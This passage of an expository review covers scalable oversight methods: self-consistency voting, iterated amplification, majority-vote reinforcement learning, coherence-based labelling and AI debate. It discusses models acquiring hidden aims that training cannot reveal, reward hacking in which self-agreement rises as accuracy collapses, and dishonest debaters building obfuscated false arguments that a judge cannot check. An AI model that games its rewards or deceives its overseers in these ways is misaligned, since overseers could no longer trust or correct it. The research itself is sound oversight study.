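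Real questions show the same pattern. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) took 64 samples per question from each of two small models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Voting raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama-3-8B. Yet it lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. The average still rose because some gains were large, up to 70 points on a single question.

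The share of questions that voting hurts overstates the damage, because it counts a question whose chance of a correct answer fell from 2% to zero the same as one whose chance fell by 40 percentage points. Voting still makes sense for anyone who cares only about the total score. But the finding is a good reason not to assume that voting helps on every question, especially when the questions are hard for the model.

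### The effective number of votes

Statisticians have a standard way to express how much shared errors reduce the value of a group. If $\rho$ is the correlation between any two votes being right, then $N$ votes are worth

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With no correlation this is simply $N$, and with perfect correlation it is 1. As $N$ grows, the effective number approaches $1/\rho$, so at a correlation of 0.1 a thousand votes are worth about ten.

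In the two-part example, the correlation is about 0.19, so the nine votes count as 3.6 independent ones, and no number of votes counts as more than 5.25. The formula describes how steady the share of right votes is from question to question. It doesn't predict accuracy, because a steadier share may still be below one half. Five independent votes at 70% would give the right majority 84% of the time, but the example can never exceed 80%.

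Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, used the formula in preparing for AIMO 3, a competition with 50 olympiad-level mathematics problems, a five-hour limit and a single graphics processor. At a correlation of 0.3, eight attempts would be worth only 2.6 independent ones. Nitarach hoped to lower the correlation by giving the attempts different instructions, such as trying small cases first or working backwards from the constraints, but this didn't measurably improve the score. Eight attempts with the original prompt solved 39.3 problems on average over 21 runs. An equal mix of four prompts solved 38, and two milder mixes solved 40 each. Runs with the original prompt ranged from 34 to 42, so a single run of each mix can't show whether it helped or hurt slightly. Changing the model made a much bigger difference. A smaller model from the same family averaged 31 with eight attempts.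 With 32 attempts it solved only 26, because each attempt had less time.

Nitarach's explanation is that the attempts were already uncorrelated, since every correlation measured in the study came out negative. That evidence is worthless, unfortunately. The estimator compares the votes on one problem with the share of right votes on that same problem, and a little algebra reduces it to

$$\hat{\rho} = -\frac{1}{N-1}$$

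whenever at least one vote is right and one is wrong. Eight votes give −0.143 whether one of them is right or seven are. To measure the correlation, one has to look at how accuracy varies between problems, which this calculation removes.

The competition's organisers also found that, given 20 attempts, the larger model produced at least one right answer on about 45.5 of the 50 problems. Nitarach attributes the gap between that and 39.3 to right answers that were outvoted by a more common wrong answer, though part of the gap comes from having 20 attempts instead of eight. A good judge might recover the outvoted answers, but a majority vote cannot.

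### Reasoning models make more similar mistakes

Models that write a long chain of reasoning before answering are usually more accurate. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, asked whether their remaining mistakes are also more alike. Althoubi used two Qwen3 models that can answer with reasoning switched on or off, without any change to the model itself. Separate reasoning and ordinary models differ in training and often in size, so comparing them would leave the cause unclear. The two modes of each Qwen3 model, plus four other models, made eight setups. Each answered 1,171 problems eight times, for 74,944 samples.

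For a problem with $n$ wrong answers, of which $n_a$ give the particular answer $a$, the study measures

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

$C$ is the probability that two wrong answers picked at random are the same. If four of six wrong samples share one answer and the other two share another, $C$ is 14/30, or 0.47. If all six differ, $C$ is 0.

Switching reasoning on raised this number in all ten comparisons (two models on five sets of problems). It rose from 0.65 to 0.77 for the smaller model on GPQA Diamond, and from 0.30 to 0.49 for the larger one on MATH-500. The two modes get different problems wrong, which alone could have produced the effect, so Althoubi repeated the analysis on problems where both modes had made at least two mistakes. One comparison had too few such problems to use, but the number was again higher with reasoning on in the other nine.

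Despite this, voting worked no less well overall for reasoning models. Reasoning also cut the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right, from 37% to 14% on average, which left fewer problems where similar mistakes could decide the vote. On MATH-500, a vote over eight samples removed about a quarter of the errors that a single sample made, both for models that reasoned and for those that didn't. Among the problems where most samples were wrong, the vote still gave the right answer on 9.8% for reasoning models and 14.4% for the others. One would expect the lower rate for reasoning models, but there were too few problems to rule out chance.

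### Giving confident samples more weight

Wang and colleagues tried weighting PaLM's answers by their probability, which could help a few right answers outvote many wrong ones if the model were more confident in the right ones. The best weighted version scored 74.1% on GSM8K, against 74.4% for a plain count, because the model gave its right and wrong solutions similar probabilities.

Althoubi tested the idea much more widely, with six kinds of signal, including the probability of the answer and the length of the response, and a seventh method that combined them. Across the eight setups and five sets of problems, this made 280 combinations. None was significantly better than plain voting after Althoubi corrected for the number of tests. Without the correction, only five looked significant, fewer than the 14 or so expected by chance.

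Weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time, and where they differed, the weighted vote was right in 56.3% of cases. In the smaller Qwen3 model, a high probability on the answer was associated with correct answers when reasoning was off and with incorrect ones when it was on. This may be because a long chain of reasoning has already determined the answer before the model writes it down, so the probability reflects how firmly the model is committed to that answer. The study used only eight samples per problem and weighted them without discarding any, so a method that discards weak samples before counting might still do better.

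### Votes across different models

A majority vote across different models should help if they make different mistakes. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models from about a dozen developers 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority vote scored 0.843, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

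The vote beat 11 of the 15 models, which averaged about 0.75 individually, so Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that voting doesn't help goes too far. Voting would have been a good choice for someone who didn't know which model was best. Using the strongest model alone would have scored six points higher, because weaker models outvoted it.

They also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and take this to mean that the models collectively know the answers. But each question had four options, so at least one of fifteen people guessing at random would be right 98.7% of the time. The figure is therefore almost no evidence of what the models know.

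*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) also found shared mistakes in smaller tests on science questions, comparing OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with three of Anthropic's Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, about twice as often as their general preferences among the options would predict. The result for GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was similar, while the result for GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 was too uncertain to support a conclusion. Some of the shared mistakes may be errors in the answer key. Even so, agreement between different companies' models is weaker evidence than agreement between independent experts would be.

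### Does agreement mean that an answer is true?

Wang and colleagues noticed that answers with more votes on GSM8K were more likely to be right, and suggested using the level of agreement to tell when a model is unsure. People now use agreement to decide which answers to trust without checking. Ding tested this use with 265,000 samples that 53 participants in a graduate computer science course had collected from GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions of it. On every test, the majority answer was more likely to be right when more of the samples agreed, but the link was weak, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59 (1 would mean that agreement ordered the questions perfectly).

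The most consistent model was among the least accurate when its samples agreed. GPT-4.1 reached at least 80% agreement in 77% of the GPQA cases, and 48% of those majority answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached that level in 62% of cases, and 36% of those answers were wrong. The participants hadn't recorded exactly which model versions they used, so Ding repeated part of the comparison with fixed versions. GPT-4.1 was again more consistent than GPT-4.1 mini, but their accuracy was exactly the same.

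Some of the agreement was unrelated to the subject of the question. When Ding shuffled the four options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer kept the same content in only 35% of cases, and its accuracy fell from 50% to 29%. The size of the drop is uncertain with so few questions, but both models also avoided option D whatever it contained. Fifty samples that see the options in the same order will share any such bias, so they can agree on an answer even when the model doesn't know it.

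Bahuguna tried to use agreement among samples to decide when a full vote was worth the extra samples. The program took eight samples, accepted the leading answer if at least 75% of them agreed, and otherwise voted with all 64. This matched the accuracy of always using 64 samples with about a third fewer, but it didn't avoid the questions on which voting lowers accuracy. On the questions where Llama-3-8B's samples agreed most, the majority answer was right only 28.6% of the time, less often than on the questions where they agreed least. Althoubi suggests that agreement failed here because errors cluster in reasoning models, but neither of Bahuguna's models was a reasoning model, so this can't be the full explanation.

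Agreement is therefore a reasonable guide to when to stop sampling. In Ding's data, stopping once a consensus had formed cut the average number of samples from 50 to about 20 without adding errors. The extra samples would only have confirmed which answer the model was most likely to give, not whether that answer was true. Likewise, when a training run uses majority answers as labels, those labels reflect the model's most likely answers, which may be wrong.

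To learn more about the truth, one has to change something the samples share. Shuffling the options tests whether the model favors certain letters, and a different model may not make the first one's errors. If nine samples are generated from only the summary of the drug trial and all nine state that the drug lowers mortality, the judge has good evidence about what the summary suggests. A single sample generated with access to the appendix could give the judge more information than another ninety generated without it.

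## Training a model on its own amplified answers

Splitting a question or voting over many samples takes extra model calls each time. Distillation avoids those calls by training the model on the resulting answers, but each round of training may also carry over mistakes from the previous one.

### The loop

The full loop of iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) is:

```
model = untrained network
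repeat:
    for each question in a new sample of questions:
        subquestions = overseer splits the question
        subanswers   = current model answers each subquestion
        answer       = overseer combines the subanswers
        save (question, answer)
    train the model to predict the saved answers
```

At first the model answers at random, so the overseer gets no help and can answer only the simplest questions. The model learns to answer those, and with its help the overseer can then answer slightly harder ones. In the drug-trial example, the model might first learn to find a death count on one page, then to compare counts across a chapter, and eventually to judge whether the whole file supports the claim. In each round, the overseer needs to split a question only once, because the model answers the smaller questions directly. The finished model answers without splitting the question,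 and it may use shortcuts that no overseer used.

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, learned through a similar loop. A neural network suggests promising moves, and a search explores what could follow from them. The search usually finds a better move than the network's first choice, so training shifts the network's suggestions towards the search's results, and the improved network then guides a better search. The rules of each game determine who wins, so a bad pattern of play eventually loses games and training removes it. But IDA has no such outside check, because its only standard for a good answer lies in how the overseer splits questions and combines the results.

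### The first experiment

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, tested the loop on five artificial tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. The simplest task starts with a rule $\sigma$ that sends each of 64 items to another item. The question is where an item $x$ ends up after up to 63 applications of the rule. To answer for 12 applications, the overseer asks where $x$ ends up after six, and then where that item ends up after six more:

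$$\sigma^{2k}(x) = \sigma^k(\sigma^k(x))$$

At the bottom are single applications of the rule, which the overseer could look up.

A short program, rather than a person, acted as the overseer. A second network learned to imitate the program's decisions so that the researchers could call the program less often. They needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls per task, whereas ordinary supervised learning, in which the model trains on true answers, needed tens of millions of examples. IDA learned the tasks almost as quickly as supervised learning, with modestly more training steps and about twice as much computation per question.

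This suggests that teaching a model how to split questions can take far less supervision than giving it the answers. But the two counts aren't directly comparable, because each call demonstrates how to split and recombine a question, while each example supplies only the final answer. The tasks were also ideal for the method, because each splits exactly into smaller versions of itself. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment doesn't show whether people can split real tasks.

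The trained model was always a little less accurate than the amplified system it imitated. The amplified system was a little less accurate than the model had been on the easier questions one level down, because a single wrong subanswer could make its answer wrong. Sixty-three applications of the rule take only five halvings, so errors could build up over only a few levels.

### Three conditions for the loop to work

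First, amplification has to improve the answers more than distillation worsens them. Even a small gain can be useful. If ten copies of a model working together do only 10% better than one copy, the model can still learn from their answers.

Second, errors must not build up. Suppose a share $e_k$ of the model's answers is wrong after round $k$, amplification multiplies that share by $m$, and distillation adds new errors at a rate $r$:

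$$e_{k+1} = m e_k + r$$

If every answer depends on two subanswers and nobody checks them, $m$ is about 2. With $r$ at 0.1%, the error rate then rises from almost zero to over 12% in seven rounds. If the overseer catches enough mistakes to lower $m$ to one half, the rate never exceeds 0.2%. The loop can therefore run for long only if each round removes more inherited errors than it creates.

Third, training must not give the model aims of its own. A model may give approved answers because it is trying to help the overseer, or because approved answers happen to serve some other goal during training. Both explanations fit the same training data, and the difference may appear only in situations that training did not cover.

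### Yudkowsky's objections and Christiano's replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, focused on the third condition in *Challenges to Christiano's Capability Amplification Proposal*, which he published in 2018 with Christiano's replies. He argued that training can produce a model that does what the overseer wants on the training questions, but that nobody knows how to ensure it does only that. Predicting a person very accurately may require a powerful reasoner, and the training data don't determine what that reasoner will do with an unfamiliar question. Even small departures from perfect imitation could be dangerous, because the next round builds on them.

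Christiano thought that IDA doesn't need perfect imitation, and that the model can be worse than a person in many ways as long as it isn't working against its overseer. The overseer, a person working with many copies of the previous model, can also spend far more effort examining an answer than the new model spent producing it. Christiano accepted that good average behaviour in training doesn't rule out a rare disaster later, and hoped that other techniques would help, such as searching for inputs that make a model misbehave or inspecting its internal workings. This is a large concession, because it makes the safety of IDA depend on techniques that IDA doesn't provide.

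Yudkowsky also doubted that safe parts add up to a safe whole. People who follow simple written rules can carry out a long computation without understanding it, and if it produces a harmful plan, their good intentions won't prevent that. Christiano's answer relied on *corrigibility*, a system's tendency to keep its overseer informed and in control and to accept correction. A mostly corrigible system would help the overseer find its remaining faults, so it should become more corrigible over time. Yudkowsky thought corrigibility was unnatural in a system that pursues goals effectively, and that departures from it would grow.

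In the formula above, Christiano expected $m$ to be below 1 for faults of this kind, and Yudkowsky expected it to be above 1. The 2018 experiment can't show who was right, because its overseer was a fixed program and its small networks learned only artificial puzzles. Training on majority votes provides better evidence about ordinary errors, but not about hidden aims.

### Majority voting as the amplifier

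Majority-vote training uses voting instead of splitting questions, and distills with reinforcement learning. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) called their version *test-time reinforcement learning* because the model trains on the test questions without seeing the correct answers. The model writes 64 responses to each question, and the most frequent final answer becomes the *pseudo-label*, which training treats as correct. A response earns a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it doesn't. Training makes the rewarded responses more likely, and the process repeats with the updated model.

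Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a high-school mathematics competition, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. Scores on the science questions of GPQA Diamond changed much less, ranging from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 4.9 across six models.

After training, the model's average single response on MATH-500 was also more accurate than a vote over 64 samples had been before training. The accuracy of the 64-sample vote itself rose from 66.4% to 85.2%. So the loop did more than copy one fixed set of majority answers into the model. Some of the improvement may have little to do with better reasoning, because a model can also gain by learning to write its answers in the expected format, and Qwen models have improved even with rewards unrelated to correctness.

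### How a wrong majority reinforces itself

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out what this reward does to a single question. Let $p$ be the share of samples that give the majority answer. If training on one vote ran to completion, the new share $p'$ would satisfy

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. The odds of the majority answer grow by the same factor every time, whether that answer is right or wrong.

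Suppose 40% of the samples give the same wrong answer, 30% give the right one, and each round doubles the odds of the majority answer. After three rounds, 84% of the samples give the wrong answer and 8% give the right one. After ten rounds, less than 0.1% give the right answer. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from 0.4 to almost 1, so training appears to be succeeding. Real updates change the samples less than this, but in the same direction.

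Drawing more samples doesn't solve the problem. Wang, Wang and colleagues prove this for questions with two possible answers in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

He et al. also trained a small model on 25 problems, one at a time, using a related reward for confident responses. For 22 of the problems, the model became more confident in the answer it already preferred. For the other three, training changed whether its preferred answer was correct.

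### Why wrong votes can still train well

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, found that later votes are better because training on each problem also changes the model's answers to others. This improvement would be hard to explain if training only made the model surer of its first choice on each problem. Each training step combines the signals from a batch of problems into one change to the model. In batches of 64 to 128 problems, a problem's own signal accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it.

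Each signal is like an arrow of length 1 that shows which way to move the model's parameters. Suppose that, with true labels, every arrow has a part of length 0.15 in a common direction, as the study's measurements of one model roughly imply. Over 256 problems, these parts add up to about 38. If 64 labels are wrong, their errors add up to 64 if they all point the same way, but only to about 8, the square root of 64, if they point in unrelated directions and mostly cancel.

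Wilson and colleagues tested this by corrupting the rewards for a fixed set of responses. When they flipped a random 20%, the expected direction of training stayed the same, within measurement error. When they flipped the same share using a rule based on response length, agreement with the true direction fell from 1 to 0.29, on a scale where 0 means unrelated. When the rule flipped 31%, the model would have moved slightly away from the true direction. Majority-vote errors behaved like the random ones. On all five models tested, they left the expected direction indistinguishable from that of training on true answers.

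The benefits carried over to problems outside the training set. Of 134 hard MATH-500 problems, 66 had a wrong majority answer before training. After 20 training steps, the majority answer was correct on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as repeated sampling alone would produce.

Training on true answers still worked better than training on majority votes. Over all of MATH-500, the accuracy of a 64-sample vote rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority-vote training and to 84.5% with true answers. Each step of majority-vote training went in almost the right direction, but that evidently wasn't enough to match the result with true answers. The errors shared a small component from one step to the next, and they accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would. The runs were short, and only one model went through full training.

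### The collapse

In longer runs, He and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on about 17,000 mathematics problems. Majority-vote training at first matched or beat training on true answers, but then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. This is reward hacking, and it can happen even without a separate judge because a model can raise its agreement with itself by making its answers more uniform. The model still collapsed after about 1,000 steps when the researchers combined the most stable of the many settings they tried.

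With the number of steps fixed at 600, the model surprisingly remained stable when trained on 32 or 128 problems but collapsed on 512 or more. In another run, the researchers chose 32 problems for which nearly all the majority answers were wrong. The model became more confident in those wrong answers, yet its accuracy on two separate competitions improved. Wrong labels alone are therefore not enough to cause a collapse.

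Peize Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains the effect of size as a race. Some parts of the model affect mainly one problem, while others affect all of them, such as a preference for a particular number. With $N$ problems, each problem supplies only $1/N$ of the training signal, so it takes longer to settle on its own answer. A shared preference collects signals from every problem and grows at a rate that doesn't depend on $N$. A larger training set therefore gives the shared preference more time to take over. The critical number of problems is about

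$$N_c \simeq \frac{\ln(1/s)}{\lambda^2 G}$$

Here $s$ is the size of the random bias that starts the process, $\lambda$ is how strongly the shared preference affects each problem, and $G$ is larger when the model starts out less sure of its answers. Beyond this number, the model in the theory ends up giving every problem the same answer.

Simulation results matched the formula. In a small network, removing the shared direction prevented the collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. The theory ranked individual networks by their risk of collapse reasonably well, but its yes-or-no predictions were no more accurate than predicting a collapse every time.

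This complicates the advice from Wilson and colleagues to train on fresh and varied problems so that errors stay unrelated. Their runs lasted only 20 steps, and variety may delay a shared bias without preventing it. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) observed in *When Self-Belief Misleads* that pseudo-label accuracy fell steadily before the model's performance did. When they removed the wrong labels, training became stable. The most likely explanation for the whole pattern is that scattered mistakes do little harm at first but become more numerous and more alike over a long run.

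Removing wrong labels requires knowing which ones they are. The same researchers obtained true answers for 20% of the problems, using a small classifier to choose those where a correction would change training most. This closed much of the gap to training on true answers alone. In a preliminary comparison, choosing the problems at random didn't prevent collapse. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an outside tool to check answers before the vote, so that a wrong answer can be rejected even if it is the most common. In a study by He and colleagues, a model checked its own solutions to puzzles that ask for an arithmetic expression with a given value. Its accuracy rose from just over 60% to more than 80%, because checking an expression is much easier than finding one. None of these remedies helps when checking an answer is as hard as producing it.

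### Labels that fit together

Majority voting treats every question separately, so it can't use the relations between answers. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, developed a method called *internal coherence maximization*, which looks for a whole set of labels that make sense together. Given a collection of mathematics solutions, for example, it labels each one true or false without access to any true labels. It scores a set of labels by

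$$U = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all the other labelled examples}) - I$$

The sum measures how well the model can predict each label $y_i$ for example $x_i$ from the other labelled examples, $I$ counts contradictions, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. Labelling two different answers to the same problem true counts as a contradiction, because they can't both be right. Without the contradiction term, labelling every example true could score well.

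Trying every possible set would take far too long, so the program searches step by step:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Pick another example and give it the label the model finds most likely in light of the others.
3. Resolve any contradictions by choosing the consistent labels with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if it raises $U$. If it lowers $U$, keep it only sometimes, and less often as the search goes on.

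The program repeats the last three steps and can go back to correct earlier examples. The model then trains on the finished labels. The table compares its accuracy with that of the same kind of model trained on other labels, including majority votes over ten GPT-4o answers.

| Task | Coherent labels | GPT-4o majority votes | Reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this mathematics solution correct? | 77.0% | 75.1% | 78.1% (true) |
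| Is this answer to a misleading question true? | 90.9% | 81.9% | 92.0% (true) |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 79.7% | 77.0% | 80.5% (true) |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.2% | 65.5% (one person's choice) |

The blog task is the most relevant to oversight because the five people the researchers recruited were right only about 60% of the time. The model therefore learned to do the task much better than its potential supervisors could, without their help. However, the model already had this ability after pretraining, and the method only had to elicit it.

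Wen and colleagues also used a version of the method to label 5,000 comparisons between chatbot replies. They trained a reward model on these labels, then used the reward model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored as well as one whose reward model had learned from Anthropic's production-grade human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. The scores came from another reward model, so they measure agreement with an existing Anthropic system. A fault shared by both assistants and that system would not lower the scores.

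The method can find only concepts that already stand out to the model. To show this, the researchers invented a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked the model which of two poems was better. Its labels matched their preference no better than chance, as expected, since nothing in the question hinted at it. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for this dependence on pretraining. It treats coherence as choosing the simplest labels by the pretrained model's standards, so the choice can be only as good as those standards.

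*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested several prompting and probing methods for getting knowledge out of models without reliable labels on the hard task. All of them did worse when the data contained a prominent feature unrelated to truth. Some also struggled when one label was much more common than the other, and they were often overconfident on questions about values. Combining several predictors helped with some misleading features but didn't solve the problem. According to the study, earlier results, which came from tidier datasets, may have been too optimistic.

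The same thing could happen with a thousand summaries of drug trials. If confident summaries differ from cautious ones more obviously than accurate summaries differ from misleading ones, a program could label every confident summary true and every cautious one false. Each label would be easy to predict from the others. When two summaries of the same trial disagreed, marking only the more confident one as true would satisfy the rule against contradictions.

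## The rules of debate and what theory promises

Majority voting and choosing labels for coherence can produce a wrong answer because neither procedure challenges an answer the model already prefers. In debate, a second model earns its reward by showing the judge what is wrong with the first model's answer.

### The game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the game for questions whose answers a person can't judge unaided. It goes as follows:

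1. Two models receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides which model won.
5. Whatever reward the winner gains, the loser loses.

Game theorists call such a game *zero-sum*. The judge's instructions can be as simple as choosing the model that said the most useful true thing. Neither model has to lie, because each chooses its own answer and both may choose the same one. But experimenters often assign one model a false answer to see whether the honest model wins.

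Debate was proposed mainly as a way to train models. Once the models have learned from many verdicts, a user can take the answer from step 2 and skip the argument. People don't have to judge every training debate, since another model can learn to predict their verdicts. When the material is too long for the judge to read, the debaters may quote small parts of it, and the rules must guarantee that the quotations are genuine.

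### From 400 pages to one line

In the drug-trial example, suppose one model, Alice, answers that the file supports the claim that the drug lowers mortality, and the other, Bob, answers that it doesn't. Alice cites the death rates in the results table, and Bob replies that they leave out the patients who stopped treatment. If Alice denies this, Bob quotes the line in the appendix, and the judge can open that page and decide. If Alice accepts it but says it makes no difference, the dispute moves to the follow-up note on how many of those patients died, and the judge still reads only a page or two.

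Amplification answered the same question with a tree of 43 copies of a model. Debate follows a single path through that tree, and the debaters choose the path. Beth Barnes makes a similar comparison on the podcast AXRP (2021), using the example of choosing a travel destination. In amplification, models do the small tasks involved, while in debate two models each propose a destination and criticise the proposals. In a later forum comment, Irving describes both methods as faster ways to evaluate one very large computation that could in principle be carried out in full.

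One path of arguments can stand in for the whole tree of possible arguments only under rules that would seem harsh in ordinary conversation. A debater wins by refuting one of its opponent's points, even if the others were good. A debater also loses if it abandons its argument for a new one, because a strong player would have started with the better argument.

If the file is sound, Bob has no line to quote against it, and the judge learns that he failed to find one despite having every reason to look. How strongly this suggests that the file is sound depends on how well Bob can search.

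### What a weak judge can decide

Computer scientists call a procedure *polynomial-time* if the number of steps it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square. They usually use this as a rough standard for what is practical. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time procedure $H$ and worked out which questions it could decide with different amounts of help.

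Alone, the judge can decide only the questions it can work out for itself. If a model may hand it a proposed solution, it can decide the problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check. If a second model may then reply, the answer to question $q$ is yes when

$$\exists x\, \forall y : H(q, x, y) = 1$$

which means that some statement $x$ survives every possible reply $y$. A judge who can compare any two holiday destinations, but could never look through all of them, can find the best one this way. Alice names a destination and Bob tries to name a better one, so Alice can be sure of winning only by naming the best.

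Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for all" to the formula. If the number of statements can grow as a power of the question's length, perfectly played debate can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a practical amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on the number of turns. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is far larger than NP.

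Counting primes shows how little the judge has to do. There are 78,498 primes below one million. Suppose Alice says 78,499, and the rules require her to also say how many are below 500,000. If she gives the true figure, 41,538, her total implies 36,961 primes in the upper half, which is one too many, so Bob points to that half. Alice then has to split it again. After about 20 halvings the two disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. Doubling the range doubles the work of counting but adds only one halving, so the judge could settle a dispute about a range too large for any computer to count through.

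For such a range, though, Bob would need to know the right count for every half. The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge never gets the last check wrong. Irving and colleagues present the result as an analogy and don't expect practical training to reach all of PSPACE. Even with perfect rules, training has to find the good strategies, so UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* relies on guarantees about how thoroughly training explores them.

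### The 2018 experiment with handwritten digits

Language models in 2018 were too weak to hold a useful debate, so the first experiment used pictures from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that saw only six pixels of each picture, all of them part of the digit. When the pixels were chosen at random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. In the debates, an honest player and a liar each announced a digit and then took turns revealing a pixel. The honest player could beat all nine possible lies on 88.9% of the pictures. With four pixels instead of six, the figures were 48.2% for random pixels and 85.2% for debate.

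The honest player won much less often when the liar didn't have to announce its lie in advance and could change its story during the game. With six pixels, the honest player's share of wins fell to 74.4%. Most successful lies were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect that this was because players could reveal only pixels belonging to the digit, so an honest player couldn't point to the gap where an 8 would have a stroke. Ought's second expert, who could only quote from a film review, had the same trouble.

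The players in this game searched through possible moves with full access to the judge, rather than learning how to play. This made them close to the perfect players that the theory assumes. The demonstration gives little evidence about arguments in words, where a true statement can still mislead.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report that when people played the game, the liars were evasive, used words with two meanings, and combined true claims to suggest something false. They changed the rules to deal with each of these tactics, but then found one they couldn't fix, which they call the *obfuscated argument*. This is a false argument split into so many hard steps that nobody can practically find the wrong step.

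Suppose the dispute is whether all 1,000 patient records in the drug trial are accurate. Alice says they are and offers 1,000 subclaims, one for each record. Both models can tell from an odd pattern in the figures that one record is false, but neither can tell which. Under simple recursive rules, Bob has to choose a record to challenge, and 999 times out of 1,000 the judge will look at it, find it accurate, and rule for Alice. If all the records were accurate, the judge would see almost the same debate, with Alice offering the same 1,000 subclaims and Bob insisting that there was an error somewhere.

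Barnes and Christiano's own example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. Quick tests can show that it isn't prime without finding its factors. A dishonest debater can still argue that it is prime by picking a number $X$ and claiming that there is no prime factor below $X$ and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but a debater that could always identify a false one could use the same skill to narrow the search until it found a factor, and RSA encryption relies on that being impractical.

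Barnes and Christiano point out that this example may be too easy to spot, because the judge could learn to distrust arguments of that form. In their physics questions, such as those about an iceberg and a ball on a string, they could build false arguments that they saw no way to tell from honest ones. To build such an argument, the debater chooses a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that the subclaim is true and supports the answer, then repeats this many times with new subclaims. A false answer then rests on many plausible subclaims, some of which are false, and the debater doesn't need to know which.

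Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if checking random steps would probably expose a flaw. This is true when the argument is short or robust enough to stay correct unless many steps are wrong. If the debaters have realistic computing power, the problems the judge can decide shrink from the complexity class PSPACE to MA, in which the judge receives one written proof and may use random checks. They thought that many important decisions have no justification short or robust enough. An expert can be right to feel 90% sure of something without being able to write down, in a reasonable time, an argument for it that a layperson could check step by step.

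### Cross-examination and writing everything out

Barnes and Christiano had introduced *cross-examination* to deal with ambiguity. In the drug trial, Alice might say early on that "5% of the patients" died, and decide only later whether "patients" means everyone who started treatment or only those who finished. Under this rule, the organisers save a copy of Alice when it makes the statement. Bob can later ask the copy what it meant, and the copy doesn't know what has been said since. A dishonest debater therefore has to settle every detail in advance or risk contradicting itself in front of the judge.

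If the debaters have unlimited computing power, cross-examination extends the theoretical result from PSPACE to NEXP, a class of problems whose solutions may be exponentially long when written out. Cross-examination doesn't help with the 1,000 records, because every copy of Alice can give the same consistent account of them without knowing which record is false.

*Doubly-efficient debate* drops the assumption that debaters have unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, starts from the idea that checking a solution is easier than finding one. A debater must write out the whole argument in steps a person could judge, not just the parts in dispute. An honest opponent with similar computing power can then always win. For the patient records, the debater would have to lay out the evidence for all 1,000 so fully that checking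 any one of them was routine.

Doubly-efficient debate gains its guarantee by covering fewer problems than recursive debate. The guarantee requires an argument that a person could follow and a model could write out in full. A model may reach a conclusion by a short route of its own, even when the version a person could follow has more steps than any model could write. Recursive debate was attractive because it avoided writing out that version.

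### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to recursion but no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the *prover*, splits a claim into subclaims. Bob, the *estimator*, only estimates how likely the subclaims are to be true, separately and in combination. Alice then chooses a subclaim, says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low, and splits that subclaim further.

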